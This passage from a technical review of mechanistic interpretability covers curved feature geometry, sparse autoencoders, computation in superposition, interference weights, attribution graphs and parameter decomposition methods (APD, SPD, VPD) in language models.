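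Another test is whether points on the circle between two days represent times between them. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* found that in Mistral 7B, "very early" on a given day lay slightly towards the previous day and "very late" slightly towards the next, and took this as a sign that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much as clock times did. Pushing the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large push along a separate early–late direction changed it by one to two hours.

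When Gupta and colleagues moved the vector steadily around the weekday circle in an early layer, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, which fits the reading with seven directions better than the one with a continuous circle. They add that weekdays are already a discrete concept, so the result may not carry over to concepts such as colours.

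### Counting characters on a curve

The evidence for a curved feature is stronger for a quantity with many values. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. Counting the space before the next word, "tin" would bring the line to 46 characters and fit, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51. The model receives tokens rather than individual characters, so it has to work out the number of characters itself.

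The researchers found ten latents that each respond to a range of positions in the line, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, with about two active at a time. They averaged the activation vectors for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. Removing these dimensions worsened the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. Replacing the vector for one count with the vector for another changed whether the model broke the line.

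If the model represented the 150 counts along a single direction, either neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart or the highest counts would need very large activations. On a curve, the vectors can have similar lengths and still be well separated. The curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the line width. One attention head rotates the curve to line up each count with a slightly larger width, so the dot product is large only when the line is nearly full. If both quantities lay along single directions, the dot product would keep growing with the count and would not single out counts near the limit.

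A linear probe still explained 98.5% of the variance in the count, so an accurate linear readout does not show that a network stores a quantity along one direction.

The researchers used their account to make the model miscount. The attention heads that attend to the start of the line also respond to the string "@@", which marks a place to restart counting in files that list code changes. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary text without changing the line's length, it drew these heads' attention away from the start of the line, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly.

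### How a dictionary covers a curve

The weekday circle shows why SAEs split such shapes. Latent activations can't be negative, so an SAE needs four latents to describe the plane by its two axes, one for each end of each axis. Reconstructing the seven days exactly with these four latents requires activations that sum to 1.27 on average, compared with 1 if each day has its own latent. The L1 penalty therefore favours seven latents that each respond to one day, even if the network uses the circle as a single feature.

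Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, say that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) captures a curve if one small, fixed group of latents can reconstruct every point on it, and tiles the curve if different latents cover different stretches. They trained five SAE designs, including TopK and Matryoshka, on a layer of Llama-3.1-8B and examined curves for concepts such as years, temperatures and colours. None of the designs captured the curves compactly, and they used many partly redundant latents, well beyond the number of dimensions each curve occupies. For years, most SAEs had some latents for the last digit, which were active every ten years, and others for the decade.

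A person could correctly label one of these latents "years ending in 7" without discovering that the model has a timeline. Gurnee and colleagues had this difficulty with the counting latents. Dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the researchers could not tell them apart by looking at their most active examples. The differences became clear only when they tested the latents on text they had wrapped at known widths.

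Steering one latent can also move the vector off the curve. Adding Thursday's vector to Monday's gives (0.10, 0.43). This is less than half the normal length and points midway between Tuesday and Wednesday. To turn Monday into Thursday, a researcher also has to subtract Monday. Bhalla and colleagues think this partly explains why steering single latents often works badly. They also suggest that tiling explains some of the differences between training runs, although Gurnee and colleagues found the counting latents again in dictionaries of different sizes.

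To find which latents belong together, Bhalla and colleagues used a statistical model from physics that estimates how strongly each latent's activity raises or lowers another's, after accounting for the rest. The strongly linked groups included known curves for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. In their tests, grouping latents by how similar their directions are, as in the search for circles in GPT-2, failed to separate the curves. They consider their own method a workaround, because latents with several roles blur the groups.

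### A code that uses size

Each of these circles and curves lies in a few dimensions, where a linear probe can find it. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues reported a code that does not separate into low-dimensional parts like these. They trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random symbols. These networks read one token at a time and keep updating a single activation vector. The smallest networks stored the symbols from every position along the same directions, using a different magnitude for each position.

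In a one-dimensional version, A is +1, B is −1, and the first, second and third symbols are multiplied by 1, 0.3 and 0.1. The sequence ABB becomes 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6. This is positive, so the first symbol is A. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.4, so the second is B, and adding 0.3 leaves −0.1, so the third is B. No single threshold can read out the second symbol, because it is B at −1.4 (BBB), A at −0.6 (BAA), B at 0.6 (ABB) and A at 1.4 (AAA). Csordás and colleagues compared the code to an onion, because one has to peel off the layers in order.

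They tested this by changing one or more symbols in the activation vector and checking whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. In networks with 48 or 64 dimensions, edits that assumed a separate set of dimensions for each position never worked, whereas edits based on the symbols' scale worked 83% and 87% of the time. With 1,024 dimensions, the edits that assumed separate dimensions always worked. The small networks seem to have adopted the onion code because they lacked room for separate dimensions. This is a problem for anyone who expects linear tools to read every compressed network, but it does not support step 4 of the argument for opacity, because the researchers did work out the code. After two linear hypotheses failed, they noticed that the networks' internal gates closed gradually, which led them to the answer. The networks were tiny and the task was artificial, so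 the result shows that such codes are possible, not that language models use them.

### Does the extra structure make networks harder to read?

Finding a weekday circle or a counting curve makes the network easier to read, because one quantity replaces a whole family of latents. This would help with dictionaries that have millions of latents. It also affects the feature count in step 1, since seven weekday features that outnumber the two dimensions of their plane become one circular feature that fits within it. Superposition would still be necessary if all the features together needed more than m dimensions.

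Finding the shapes is the harder part. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress with probes and interventions alone because they did not yet know that the model tracked the character count and the line width separately. They got the clue they needed from SAE-like latents. They say that the geometric analysis took a lot of researcher time and is difficult to apply to concepts that are hard to measure. The search in GPT-2 found few interpretable shapes, and the researchers could not tell whether few exist or whether most have more than two dimensions.

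A surface with many dimensions, none of which people have a word for, would be a better candidate for intrinsic opacity than overlapping directions. None of these studies found such a surface that researchers could not analyze. Nobody can picture the six-dimensional counting curve, but Gurnee and colleagues explained it by looking at a few dimensions at a time and testing their explanation with interventions.

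A clear shape can suggest the wrong mechanism. Llama-3.1-8B stores months on a circle, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found that it uses ordinary addition to find the month six months after August, rather than moving halfway round the circle. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the relevant part of the activation vector was copied from month questions into plain addition problems, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time and never gave a month. The same 28 neurons in layer 18 did the adding for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. The circle for the answer became reliably detectable only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

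## Computation on superposed features

Step 5 of the argument for intrinsic opacity is that people might recover every feature and still be unable to read what the network does with them. For example, someone who had mapped the circle of months in Llama-3.1-8B perfectly could still have been wrong about how the model calculates with months. The computation would be hardest to read if a layer calculated more new features than it has neurons, because each neuron would then take part in many calculations at once.

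### Many functions from shared neurons

Suppose that features are either on (1) or off (0), and a later layer has to compute whether features A and B are both on. One neuron can do this with weights of 1 for A and B and a bias of −1. Its output is ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 if both are on, and 0 otherwise. But with one neuron per pair, covering every pair of 1,000 features would take 499,500 neurons.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) proved that a layer can compute the AND of every pair of features with far fewer neurons than pairs, if only a few features are on at once. In the construction, each neuron connects to a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it fires whenever at least two of its features are on. The average output of all the neurons connected to both feature A and feature B then indicates whether both are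 on.

As an illustration, take 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and connect each neuron to each feature with a probability of 5%. Each neuron then has about 50 features, and any two features share about 25 neurons. The readout for "A and B" gives these values on average:

| Features that are on | Correct answer | Average readout |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.05 |
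| C and D | 0 | 0.0025 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 1.05 |

When A and C are on, a readout neuron fires wrongly only if it also connects to C, and 5% of them do. A threshold of one half therefore gives the right answer in every row. The layer computes about 50 ANDs per neuron.

A single neuron in this layer looks uninterpretable because it fires for any of about 1,225 pairs of unrelated features, and the examples that activate it most strongly would have no common theme. Someone who knows the connections can still read every AND using a one-sentence rule.

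The values in the table are averages, and by chance some sets of three features share many more neurons than expected. To rule this out for every input, the proof requires a number of neurons that includes a factor of log d to the eighth power. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features this factor alone is about 25 billion. The theorem therefore describes how the required number of neurons grows but is no guide to the size of a practical network.

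It also assumes that the layer receives each feature on its own input. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the layer first has to separate them, and the required width grows roughly as √d. When the calculation is repeated over many layers, small readout errors feed into the next layer and can grow. Hänni and colleagues insert layers that push each value back towards 0 or 1, which lets a network of width m imitate logical circuits about m^1.5 wide, ignoring logarithmic factors.

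Language models may correct errors too. Hänni and colleagues cite as weak evidence follow-up experiments on GPT-2 small, in which slightly changing an activation vector hardly changed the output. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites more recent work that reports error correction for specific features in large language models.

Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights lets a suitable weighted sum read out any pairwise AND. A probe could therefore find "French and mentions a dog" in a layer that never learned to combine the two.

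### Why computing costs more than storing

If the number of active features is fixed, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that computing on features takes many more neurons than storing them. The proof concerns a fixed architecture whose weights determine which task it performs. One family of tasks is to compute an ordered list of d′ ANDs, each of two input features. Another is to permute the input features.

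The proof treats each of the d′! possible orders of a given set of d′ ANDs as a separate task. The network needs different weights for each task, so the weights must contain at least log₂(d′!) bits, or roughly d′ log d′. A layer of width m has about m² weights. With a constant number of layers and of bits per weight, m must therefore be at least about √(d′ log d′).

For a million outputs, log₂(d′!) is about 18.5 million bits. A square matrix of 8-bit weights must be at least 1,520 wide to hold that many. A matrix 4,096 wide can compute at most about 6.3 million outputs, although 4,096 dimensions have room for about 6 × 10¹⁷ directions with overlaps below 0.2. The bound still allows a layer to compute in superposition, with about 1,500 features per dimension, but it rules out computing exponentially many arbitrary features.

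The limit holds even if the network gets a minority of the relevant inputs wrong, because the tasks differ from each other on enough inputs. It assumes that the order of the outputs matters, as it does in a real network, where later layers read each result from a particular direction. Adler and Shavit's lower bound is weaker if the order doesn't matter.

The limit applies to a family of tasks, not to any single function. Hänni and colleagues' layer can compute all pairwise ANDs with fewer neurons than the bound would suggest because its task is always the same, so its weights don't have to select one. Anyone who wants a particular AND must supply the readout, which the construction doesn't count. A trained language model is also a single function, but the bound still seems relevant to it, mainly because much of what a model learns, such as which person was born in which city, is close to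 an arbitrary list.

This result supports both sides of the dispute. The weights limit how many arbitrary features a network can compute, so the number of hidden calculations is limited too, and people have all the weights. But the counting argument also applies to explanations. A complete account of a million arbitrary ANDs, in any notation, needs at least the same 18.5 million bits (2.3 megabytes). That is about as much text as four or five novels, which is long but within human reach, though a large model presumably computes far more.

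Adler and Shavit also described a network with a width of about √d′ log d′, which is close to the limit. When each input feeds only a few outputs, the network gives each output its own random set of neurons and sends both inputs of the AND to that set. Adler, Shavit and another colleague later found the same arrangement in small networks that had learned such tasks by ordinary training. The proofs cover only on/off features, and the required width grows exponentially with the number of active features.

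### Does training find such circuits?

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute values of sparse features, which takes two ReLUs per feature if the features do not share neurons. Shi and colleagues describe one trick the network learned. When a feature wrongly raised an unrelated output, a second neuron pushed that output below zero, and the final ReLU set it to zero.

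Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They wanted a network with known mechanisms for trying out a method that splits weights into parameter components. The network received 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1 and had to output x + ReLU(x) for each, using only 50 neurons. A simple strategy is to give 50 of the functions a neuron each and ignore the rest. The trained network had a lower loss than this strategy would give, so it appeared to compute more functions than it had neurons. Braun and colleagues were not sure that superposition was the explanation, so they called the phenomenon "compressed computation".

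Their caution was justified. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the lower loss to a side effect of the design. The network stored its inputs along 100 random directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. Random directions in a space that size typically overlap by about 0.03, so a little of each input leaked into the outputs for the others. In effect, the neurons had to learn

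y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where M is a table of small numbers that describes the leaks. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network did no better than the simple strategy. A network that had trained with the leaks lost its advantage as soon as it continued training without them. Larger leaks gave a lower loss, up to a typical size of about 0.03. Bhagat and colleagues did not fully work out how the network exploits the leaks, but the advantage clearly depended on them.

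Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the leaks and changed the loss. Heimersheim also co-wrote the two earlier papers. The network again learned only 50 of the 100 functions with the usual squared error, but it learned all 100 about equally well with the fourth power of the error. This is probably because higher powers penalize large errors more. One error of 1 adds less to the loss than ten errors of 0.4 if we square them (1 against 1.6), but much more if we take the fourth power (1 against 0.26). Every exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, also led to shared neurons.

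They then worked out how the network did it. Each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 sets. The output weights read each feature mostly from the neurons in its set. To test this, the researchers placed one feature's activations on another feature's neurons. The network's strongest output was then the second feature in every pair they tested. A description made up of the sets and three numbers gave a loss 1.13 times that of the trained network, while the simple strategy's loss was 28 times as high. Sets that the researchers designed worked about as well as the learned ones. They report that other researchers independently found similar codes in networks with a different task.

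So people have read a computation in superposition almost completely, which contradicts step 5 in its most general form. However, the network had only 10,000 weights, and the researchers knew in advance what its inputs and outputs meant. In a language model, they would have to get those meanings from dictionaries that miss some features and split others. The result also doesn't show that language models compute this way, since the same network did only half of its task when trained with a different loss. Language models are trained with a third kind of loss, which penalises low probability for the correct next token.

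### Connections that exist by accident

A table of how strongly each feature in one layer affects each feature in a later one would help researchers read a computation from the weights. They call the table's entries virtual weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that some virtual weights are large only because feature directions overlap.

This happens in the earlier example, where an early layer stores French along (0.6, 0.8), dogs along (−0.8, 0.6) and cooking along (1, 0). Suppose that a later neuron detects recipes by reading along the cooking direction. Its virtual weights are the dot products of (1, 0) with the three directions, which are 1 for cooking, 0.6 for French and −0.8 for dogs. The French weight may reflect a learned association, if French texts in the training data contain more recipes and training made use of the overlap.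 But the weight would also be 0.6 if French had nothing to do with recipes, so it doesn't show on its own whether the network learned to connect the two.

Olah and colleagues regard such interference weights as a central obstacle to understanding a model as a whole, rather than its response to one text. A 2026 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread showed that these weights occur outside toy models, identifying one in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss. The note also found helpful and harmful weights at every size, so looking only at the largest weights will miss important connections and pick up accidental ones.

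Research in the Transformer Circuits Thread uses two measures to distinguish interference weights from meaningful ones. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much it affects the function the model computes, and this exposes some interference weights. Its helpfulness is the change in loss from removing that weight alone, which researchers can calculate for only some weights. Such tests make a network's opacity relative to the methods used to study it, but they take a lot of computation, because there are a trillion virtual weights between two layers with a million features each.

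Reading the computation also requires deciding what to include. If the French weight is an accident, an explanation of what the model has learned to do would leave it out, but an explanation of the model's mistakes would need it, because the weight still makes the model slightly more likely to expect a recipe in a French text.

### Tracing one answer at a time

The main activation-based reply to step 5 avoids the full table. It starts with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that takes an MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output from a few active latents. These latents replace the layer's neurons and are easier to describe.

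Researchers can then draw an attribution graph for a particular prompt, using the method in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025). The graph shows which latents were active and how much each contributed to later latents and to the output. Suppose the cooking latent has strength 3 and the French latent has strength 2 on some text. With the virtual weights above, the recipe latent receives 3 × 1 = 3 from cooking and 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 from French. The dog latent is off and contributes nothing, whatever its weight. All but a few latents are off, so most interference weights have no effect, which Olah and colleagues give as their main motivation for studying attribution graphs. Interference between two active latents remains in the graph, but that interference did affect the answer.

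The graphs leave out two things. A transcoder never reproduces its layer exactly, so the graph needs error nodes, which represent the difference between the layer's real output and the predicted one. If the recipe latent also receives 0.8 from an error node, then 16% of its total of 5 is unexplained. The standard method also freezes attention, meaning that it takes as given how much each token attends to the others. The graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why the model attended there. For tasks that consist largely of determining where to attend, the graph misses the main part of the computation.

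*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that attribution graphs gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers were judging their own method, and the examples they published are ones that worked. Each graph covers a single prompt, so even many good graphs would not show what the model does on an input that nobody has traced. This is why interference weights matter to anyone who wants general conclusions.

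Researchers can fill some of the gaps by hand, as Gurnee and colleagues did for the attention heads that compare a line's length with the permitted width, but their work covered only one narrow skill. Goodfire observes that it has been hard to break down both attention layers and MLP layers with the same activation-based method. Parameter components are meant to handle both kinds of layer in the same way, by splitting up the weights.

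## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parameter components that add up to the original weights, such that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. Each component should carry out one mechanism, such as recalling a fact or detecting a kind of word, so the method isolates mechanisms directly. An SAE breaks up an activation vector that such mechanisms produce, and researchers still have to work out which weights produced it.

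### Five features in two dimensions

Braun and colleagues illustrate the idea with the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, which stores features as h = Wf and reads them back as f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). With five sparse features and two dimensions, the columns of W can point to the corners of a pentagon:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dimension | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
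| Second dimension | 0 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

This matrix is the sum of five components, each a matrix of the same size with one of the columns filled in and zeros everywhere else. Suppose only feature 2 is on, with strength 1. The activation vector is then the second column, (0.31, 0.95), and its dot products with the five columns are 0.31, 1, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. With a bias of −0.31, the ReLU returns 0.69 for feature 2 and zero for the others. If we delete the other four components, the dot products become 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, but the output is the same.

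With a bias of only −0.2, the full network would also output 0.11 for features 1 and 3, and deleting their components would remove these small errors. Braun and colleagues therefore call the two outputs only almost identical.

The match is worse when features 1 and 3 are on together. Their columns add up to (0.19, 0.59), which points along the column for feature 2. With the bias of −0.31, the network wrongly outputs 0.31 for feature 2 and 0 for features 1 and 3. Components 1 and 3 alone would output 0 for every feature, so we also need component 2 to reproduce the mistake. Such inputs are rare if the features are sparse.

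Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into simple parts, cannot find these five components because it never gives more parts than the matrix's smaller dimension, which is two here. For the pentagon, one valid decomposition is the top row and the bottom row. Each row mixes several features, and every feature except the first needs both rows. Braun and colleagues note that earlier researchers found interpretable structure in weights with this method and with non-negative matrix factorisation, but both methods have the same limit.

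### Learning the components

The method that Braun and colleagues published in January 2025, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), finds components by training them. Each component is as large as the whole network, and training reduces three losses:

- Faithfulness is the average squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components.
- Minimality is the difference between the network's output on an input and its output when it runs on only the k components that matter most for that input. APD estimates how much each component matters from gradients.
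- Simplicity is the sum of |λ|ᵖ over the singular values λ of the components in use, with p below 1. It stands in for the rank of the components' matrices.

Each loss rules out a useless decomposition. Without simplicity, a single component could contain the whole network. Without minimality, each weight could be its own component, and most inputs would need nearly all of them. Without faithfulness, the components could imitate the network's outputs using calculations it does not perform.

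On the pentagon, APD learned components that pointed almost exactly along the true columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11% too short. With 40 features in ten dimensions, the similarity was 0.996 and the components were about 6% too short.

Braun and colleagues also used the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, although later work disputes whether it computes in superposition. APD found a component for each function, spread over the same neurons the network uses for that function. To test the components, the researchers removed half of them at a time. The output usually changed little if they kept the components for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply if they didn't. Some components also partly computed a second function. When the researchers divided the neurons between two layers, APD found components that spanned both layers, but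 more of them mixed two functions.

APD needed too much memory and computation for anything but toy networks. Splitting 28 million weights into 10,000 full-size components would require storing 280 billion numbers. The results also depended heavily on k, the number of components assumed to be active on each input, and nobody knows that number in advance for a real network.

### Random removals

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made three changes to deal with these problems. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. Each one reads its input along one direction and writes its output along another, like the five components in the pentagon example. Storing a subcomponent of a 768 by 3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has dimensions, so the method can separate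 overlapping features. Rank-one parts are already simple, so SPD drops the simplicity loss, which had worked against faithfulness and shortened the components. Researchers can later group subcomponents that work together into full components.

SPD also replaces the gradient estimates and the fixed k. Gradients describe the effect of tiny changes, and removing a component is not a tiny change. SPD instead trains a small network for each subcomponent to predict its causal importance g, a number between 0 and 1. It should be possible to remove all or part of the subcomponent without changing the output if g is 0, but not if g is 1.

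To enforce this, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random factor

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays whole, while one with an importance of 0.2 keeps between 20% and 100% of its size. Training penalises any difference between the output of the randomly reduced network and that of the original. Another loss, the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, pushes the importances towards zero. Without it, the predictor could avoid all errors by calling everything important.

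Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey had tried local loss landscape decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues describe it as a search for low-rank parts of the weights that can be combined, a few at a time, to reconstruct the gradients of a measure of how the output differs from a baseline. Like APD, it relies on gradients, whereas SPD removes parts and checks the effect.

SPD recovered the columns of the toy autoencoders with an average cosine similarity of 1.000 and lengths within about 1% of the true ones. Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted an identity matrix, which passes its input through unchanged, between the two steps of the pentagon network. A transcoder could keep splitting such a layer into ever narrower latents. APD failed on this network. SPD had 20 subcomponents available for each matrix but used five for the columns and two for the identity matrix, the fewest that can add up to it.

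### The worst combination of removals

SPD's random factors rarely produce the most damaging combination of removals. Suppose 100 subcomponents count as unimportant on some input, and half of them add 0.1 to the score for a word while the other half subtract 0.1, so that together they contribute nothing. Random factors typically change the score by about 0.3, but removing only the 50 that subtract raises it by 5.

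In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore added an adversarial loss to create adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). An optimiser searches for the factors that damage the output most, within the limits set by the importances. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and their importances to reduce the damage.

They demand this because a weaker test would accept a lookup table. For every training text, one could invent a separate component that reproduces the network's output on that text, and call it unimportant on all others. If the test removes all the unimportant components at once, this scheme gets a perfect score while revealing nothing about how the network works. The scheme fails if some of the unimportant components stay on, because they disturb the output. The strict test also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of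 components explains one text and another set explains a second text, the two sets together should give approximately the right output on both.

VPD also penalizes how often a subcomponent is important, because two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes merge into one rank-one matrix. If a subcomponent is fully important on n tokens, its penalty is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). This expression is about 666 for a merged subcomponent that is important on 100 tokens, but only about 567 in total for two separate ones that are important on 50 tokens each. VPD treats whatever the subcomponents don't cover as a remainder, which must be removable on every input.

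| | APD | SPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | As large as the network | Rank-one, within one matrix | Rank-one, within one matrix |
| Importance | Gradients and a fixed k | Learned from each part's own activation | Learned from activations in all layers |
| Removal test | All unimportant parts at once | Random amounts | Random and most damaging amounts |
| Simplicity | Penalty on singular values | Rank of one | Rank of one and penalty on frequency |

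### A language model in about 10,000 parts

Before VPD, researchers had tried the approach on small transformers. Bushnaq and colleagues cite work that recovered induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, from a transformer trained on a toy task. Researchers had also applied SPD to one layer of GPT-2 small, but they did not check the most damaging removals.

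Bushnaq and colleagues trained a language model with four layers, 67 million parameters and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. They split the 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers, which contain about 28 million of the parameters, into 38,912 subcomponents. In the main run, 9,972 of these stayed live, and the model needed an average of 205 per token.

They also repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents. The number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. (The main run used a different threshold, so its count is higher.) By contrast, the number of live latents in transcoders for the same model grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

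The table gives the loss when the model runs on the subcomponents without the remainder. For each loss, the last column gives the share of training compute the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
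| Only subcomponents with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The subcomponents identified as important therefore account for much less of the model's ability than the full set does. The SAE for GPT-4 had a similar share, about 10%, and replaced only one layer, but the two figures are hard to compare because GPT-4 is much larger.

The live subcomponents also don't show that the model has more mechanisms than dimensions. They average 415 per matrix, fewer than the 768 that singular value decomposition could give. Some matrices may still have more than 768, and a better decomposition might find more parts.

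To test readability, the researchers showed a language model several texts on which a part was active and one on which it was not, and asked it to pick out the odd one. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as the latents of transcoders trained in the usual way, once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. VPD also needed fewer active parts than standard transcoders to reach the same accuracy, but this advantage disappeared when all the methods were trained on the same objectives.

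### What the parts do

The benefit of decomposing the weights is clearest in attention layers, because attribution graphs usually take attention as given. In an attention layer, one matrix turns the current token's activation vector into a query, and another turns each earlier token's vector into a key. The dot product of the query and key is a score that determines how strongly the current token attends to the earlier one. If both matrices are written as sums of subcomponents, the score is also a sum, with one term for each pair of a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent. For example, if the query subcomponent responds to the current token with strength 2, the key subcomponent responds to an earlier token with strength 3, and their write directions have a dot product of 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The model also adjusts the dot product for the distance between the tokens.

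In the second layer, Bushnaq and colleagues found a query part that responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It pairs with one key part that responds to "it" and another that responds mainly to "there". Together, these parts make the model attend from the verb back to "it" or "there" in phrases such as "it is" and "there is". The mechanism is crude and sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

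Another pair is important on nearly every token and makes the model attend to the tokens just before the current one. Removing its query part sharply reduced this attention in every head that had shown it strongly. Researchers who study heads one at a time would have to piece this behaviour together from several of them.

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced how the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost", with probability 0.586. One pathway carries the information that the princess is female from "princess" to "lost" through attention in the last layer. When they removed the part of attention that delivers this information, the model predicted "his" instead. Another pathway detects the verb and makes pronouns more likely.

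Six subcomponents were enough to predict "her" when the researchers removed all the others, and the probability rose to 0.895. But when an optimiser chose which of the other subcomponents to leave on, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six can produce the word, but they don't suppress other parts of the network that favour different words. An explanation that had to work under such choices needed 150 subcomponents, and even then the probability fell to 0.443. The explanation for "The prince lost" needed 160, of which 95 also appeared in the explanation for the princess.

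In their last experiment, the researchers edited the model by hand. One subcomponent in the third layer is active almost only at the start of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write direction with one that makes the letter "o" more likely, so that the model completed emoticons as surprised faces. Ordinary training on 947 examples gave a better trade-off between the intended change and side effects than the hand edit did, and the researchers admit that they picked an easy case. The edit still shows that the subcomponent does what its activity suggests.

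### Objections

The largest decomposition here covers a model that is tiny by current standards, and its explanations are not fully reliable. A search for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unimportant parts produced a KL divergence of 0.83 between the model's original and altered predictions after 20 steps, and 40 after 320 steps. So removing some combinations of these parts ruins the output.

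Bushnaq and colleagues expect that better training can reduce this problem, but they don't want to remove it completely. Overlapping features leave small accidental effects throughout a network, and an optimiser can add up many of them. A decomposition that had to survive every such combination would have to treat these effects as important, which would make its explanations much longer. Bushnaq and colleagues have no settled rule for how much damage to tolerate.

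Rank-one subcomponents may also be smaller than the network's mechanisms. The researchers grouped subcomponents that are important on the same tokens, but this can miss mechanisms that use one matrix at one token and another matrix at a different token, as attention does. They did not tune the grouping carefully and rarely used it.

Although the subcomponents add up to the original weights, their effects do not add up in the same way. If one subcomponent sends 3 to a ReLU neuron and another sends −2, the neuron outputs 1, whereas separately they would produce 3 and 0. Explaining a computation therefore also requires working out how the subcomponents interact at the neurons. The researchers' graphs reduce each interaction to a single number, so one can't calculate the model's output from them. Early results suggest that the interactions are simpler than they could be, but Bushnaq and colleagues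 do not consider these results definitive.

Parameter decomposition also assumes that a network's weights are a sum of separate mechanisms. If a network used all of its weights equally on every input, no useful split would exist. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey co-wrote all three papers, so the evidence for these methods comes mainly from the people who designed them. They have published their code, which lets others check the results.

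### Are the parts unique?

Weights restrict the choice of parts more than activations do. A dictionary can grow without limit, but components have to add up to a fixed set of weights. Braun and colleagues argue that a network can't have more mechanisms than it has weights. The stable number of live subcomponents is good evidence that VPD avoids the splitting that affects SAEs.

Runs that find the same number of parts may still find different parts. In the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons, APD split the output matrix into about 100 components, one per function. SPD found a single block of rank 50, which can be divided into 50 directions in many ways. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD split the matrix wrongly because k was badly chosen, but SPD also split the block into about 100 parts when the penalty on importance was too high. Their results on networks with several layers also depended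 on the random seed.

The losses do not rule out absorption either. Take the directions **s** for "begins with S" and **t** for "short" from the earlier example, and suppose that a matrix turns them into the outputs **a** and **b**. We can split the matrix in two ways:

W = **a** **s**ᵀ + **b** **t**ᵀ = **a** (**s** − **t**)ᵀ + (**a** + **b**) **t**ᵀ.

For "sun", the activation vector is **s**, and either split needs only its first part. For "short", the vector is **s** + **t**. The first split needs both parts, but in the second split the first part, the one for S, contributes **a** × (1 − 1) = 0, and the other part writes **a** + **b**. Removing some or all of the first part therefore leaves the output unchanged, so VPD's losses favour the second split. Both splits have two live parts, so counting them would not reveal the difference. The calculation assumes that the two features always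 have equal strength, and the advantage shrinks if their strengths vary separately.

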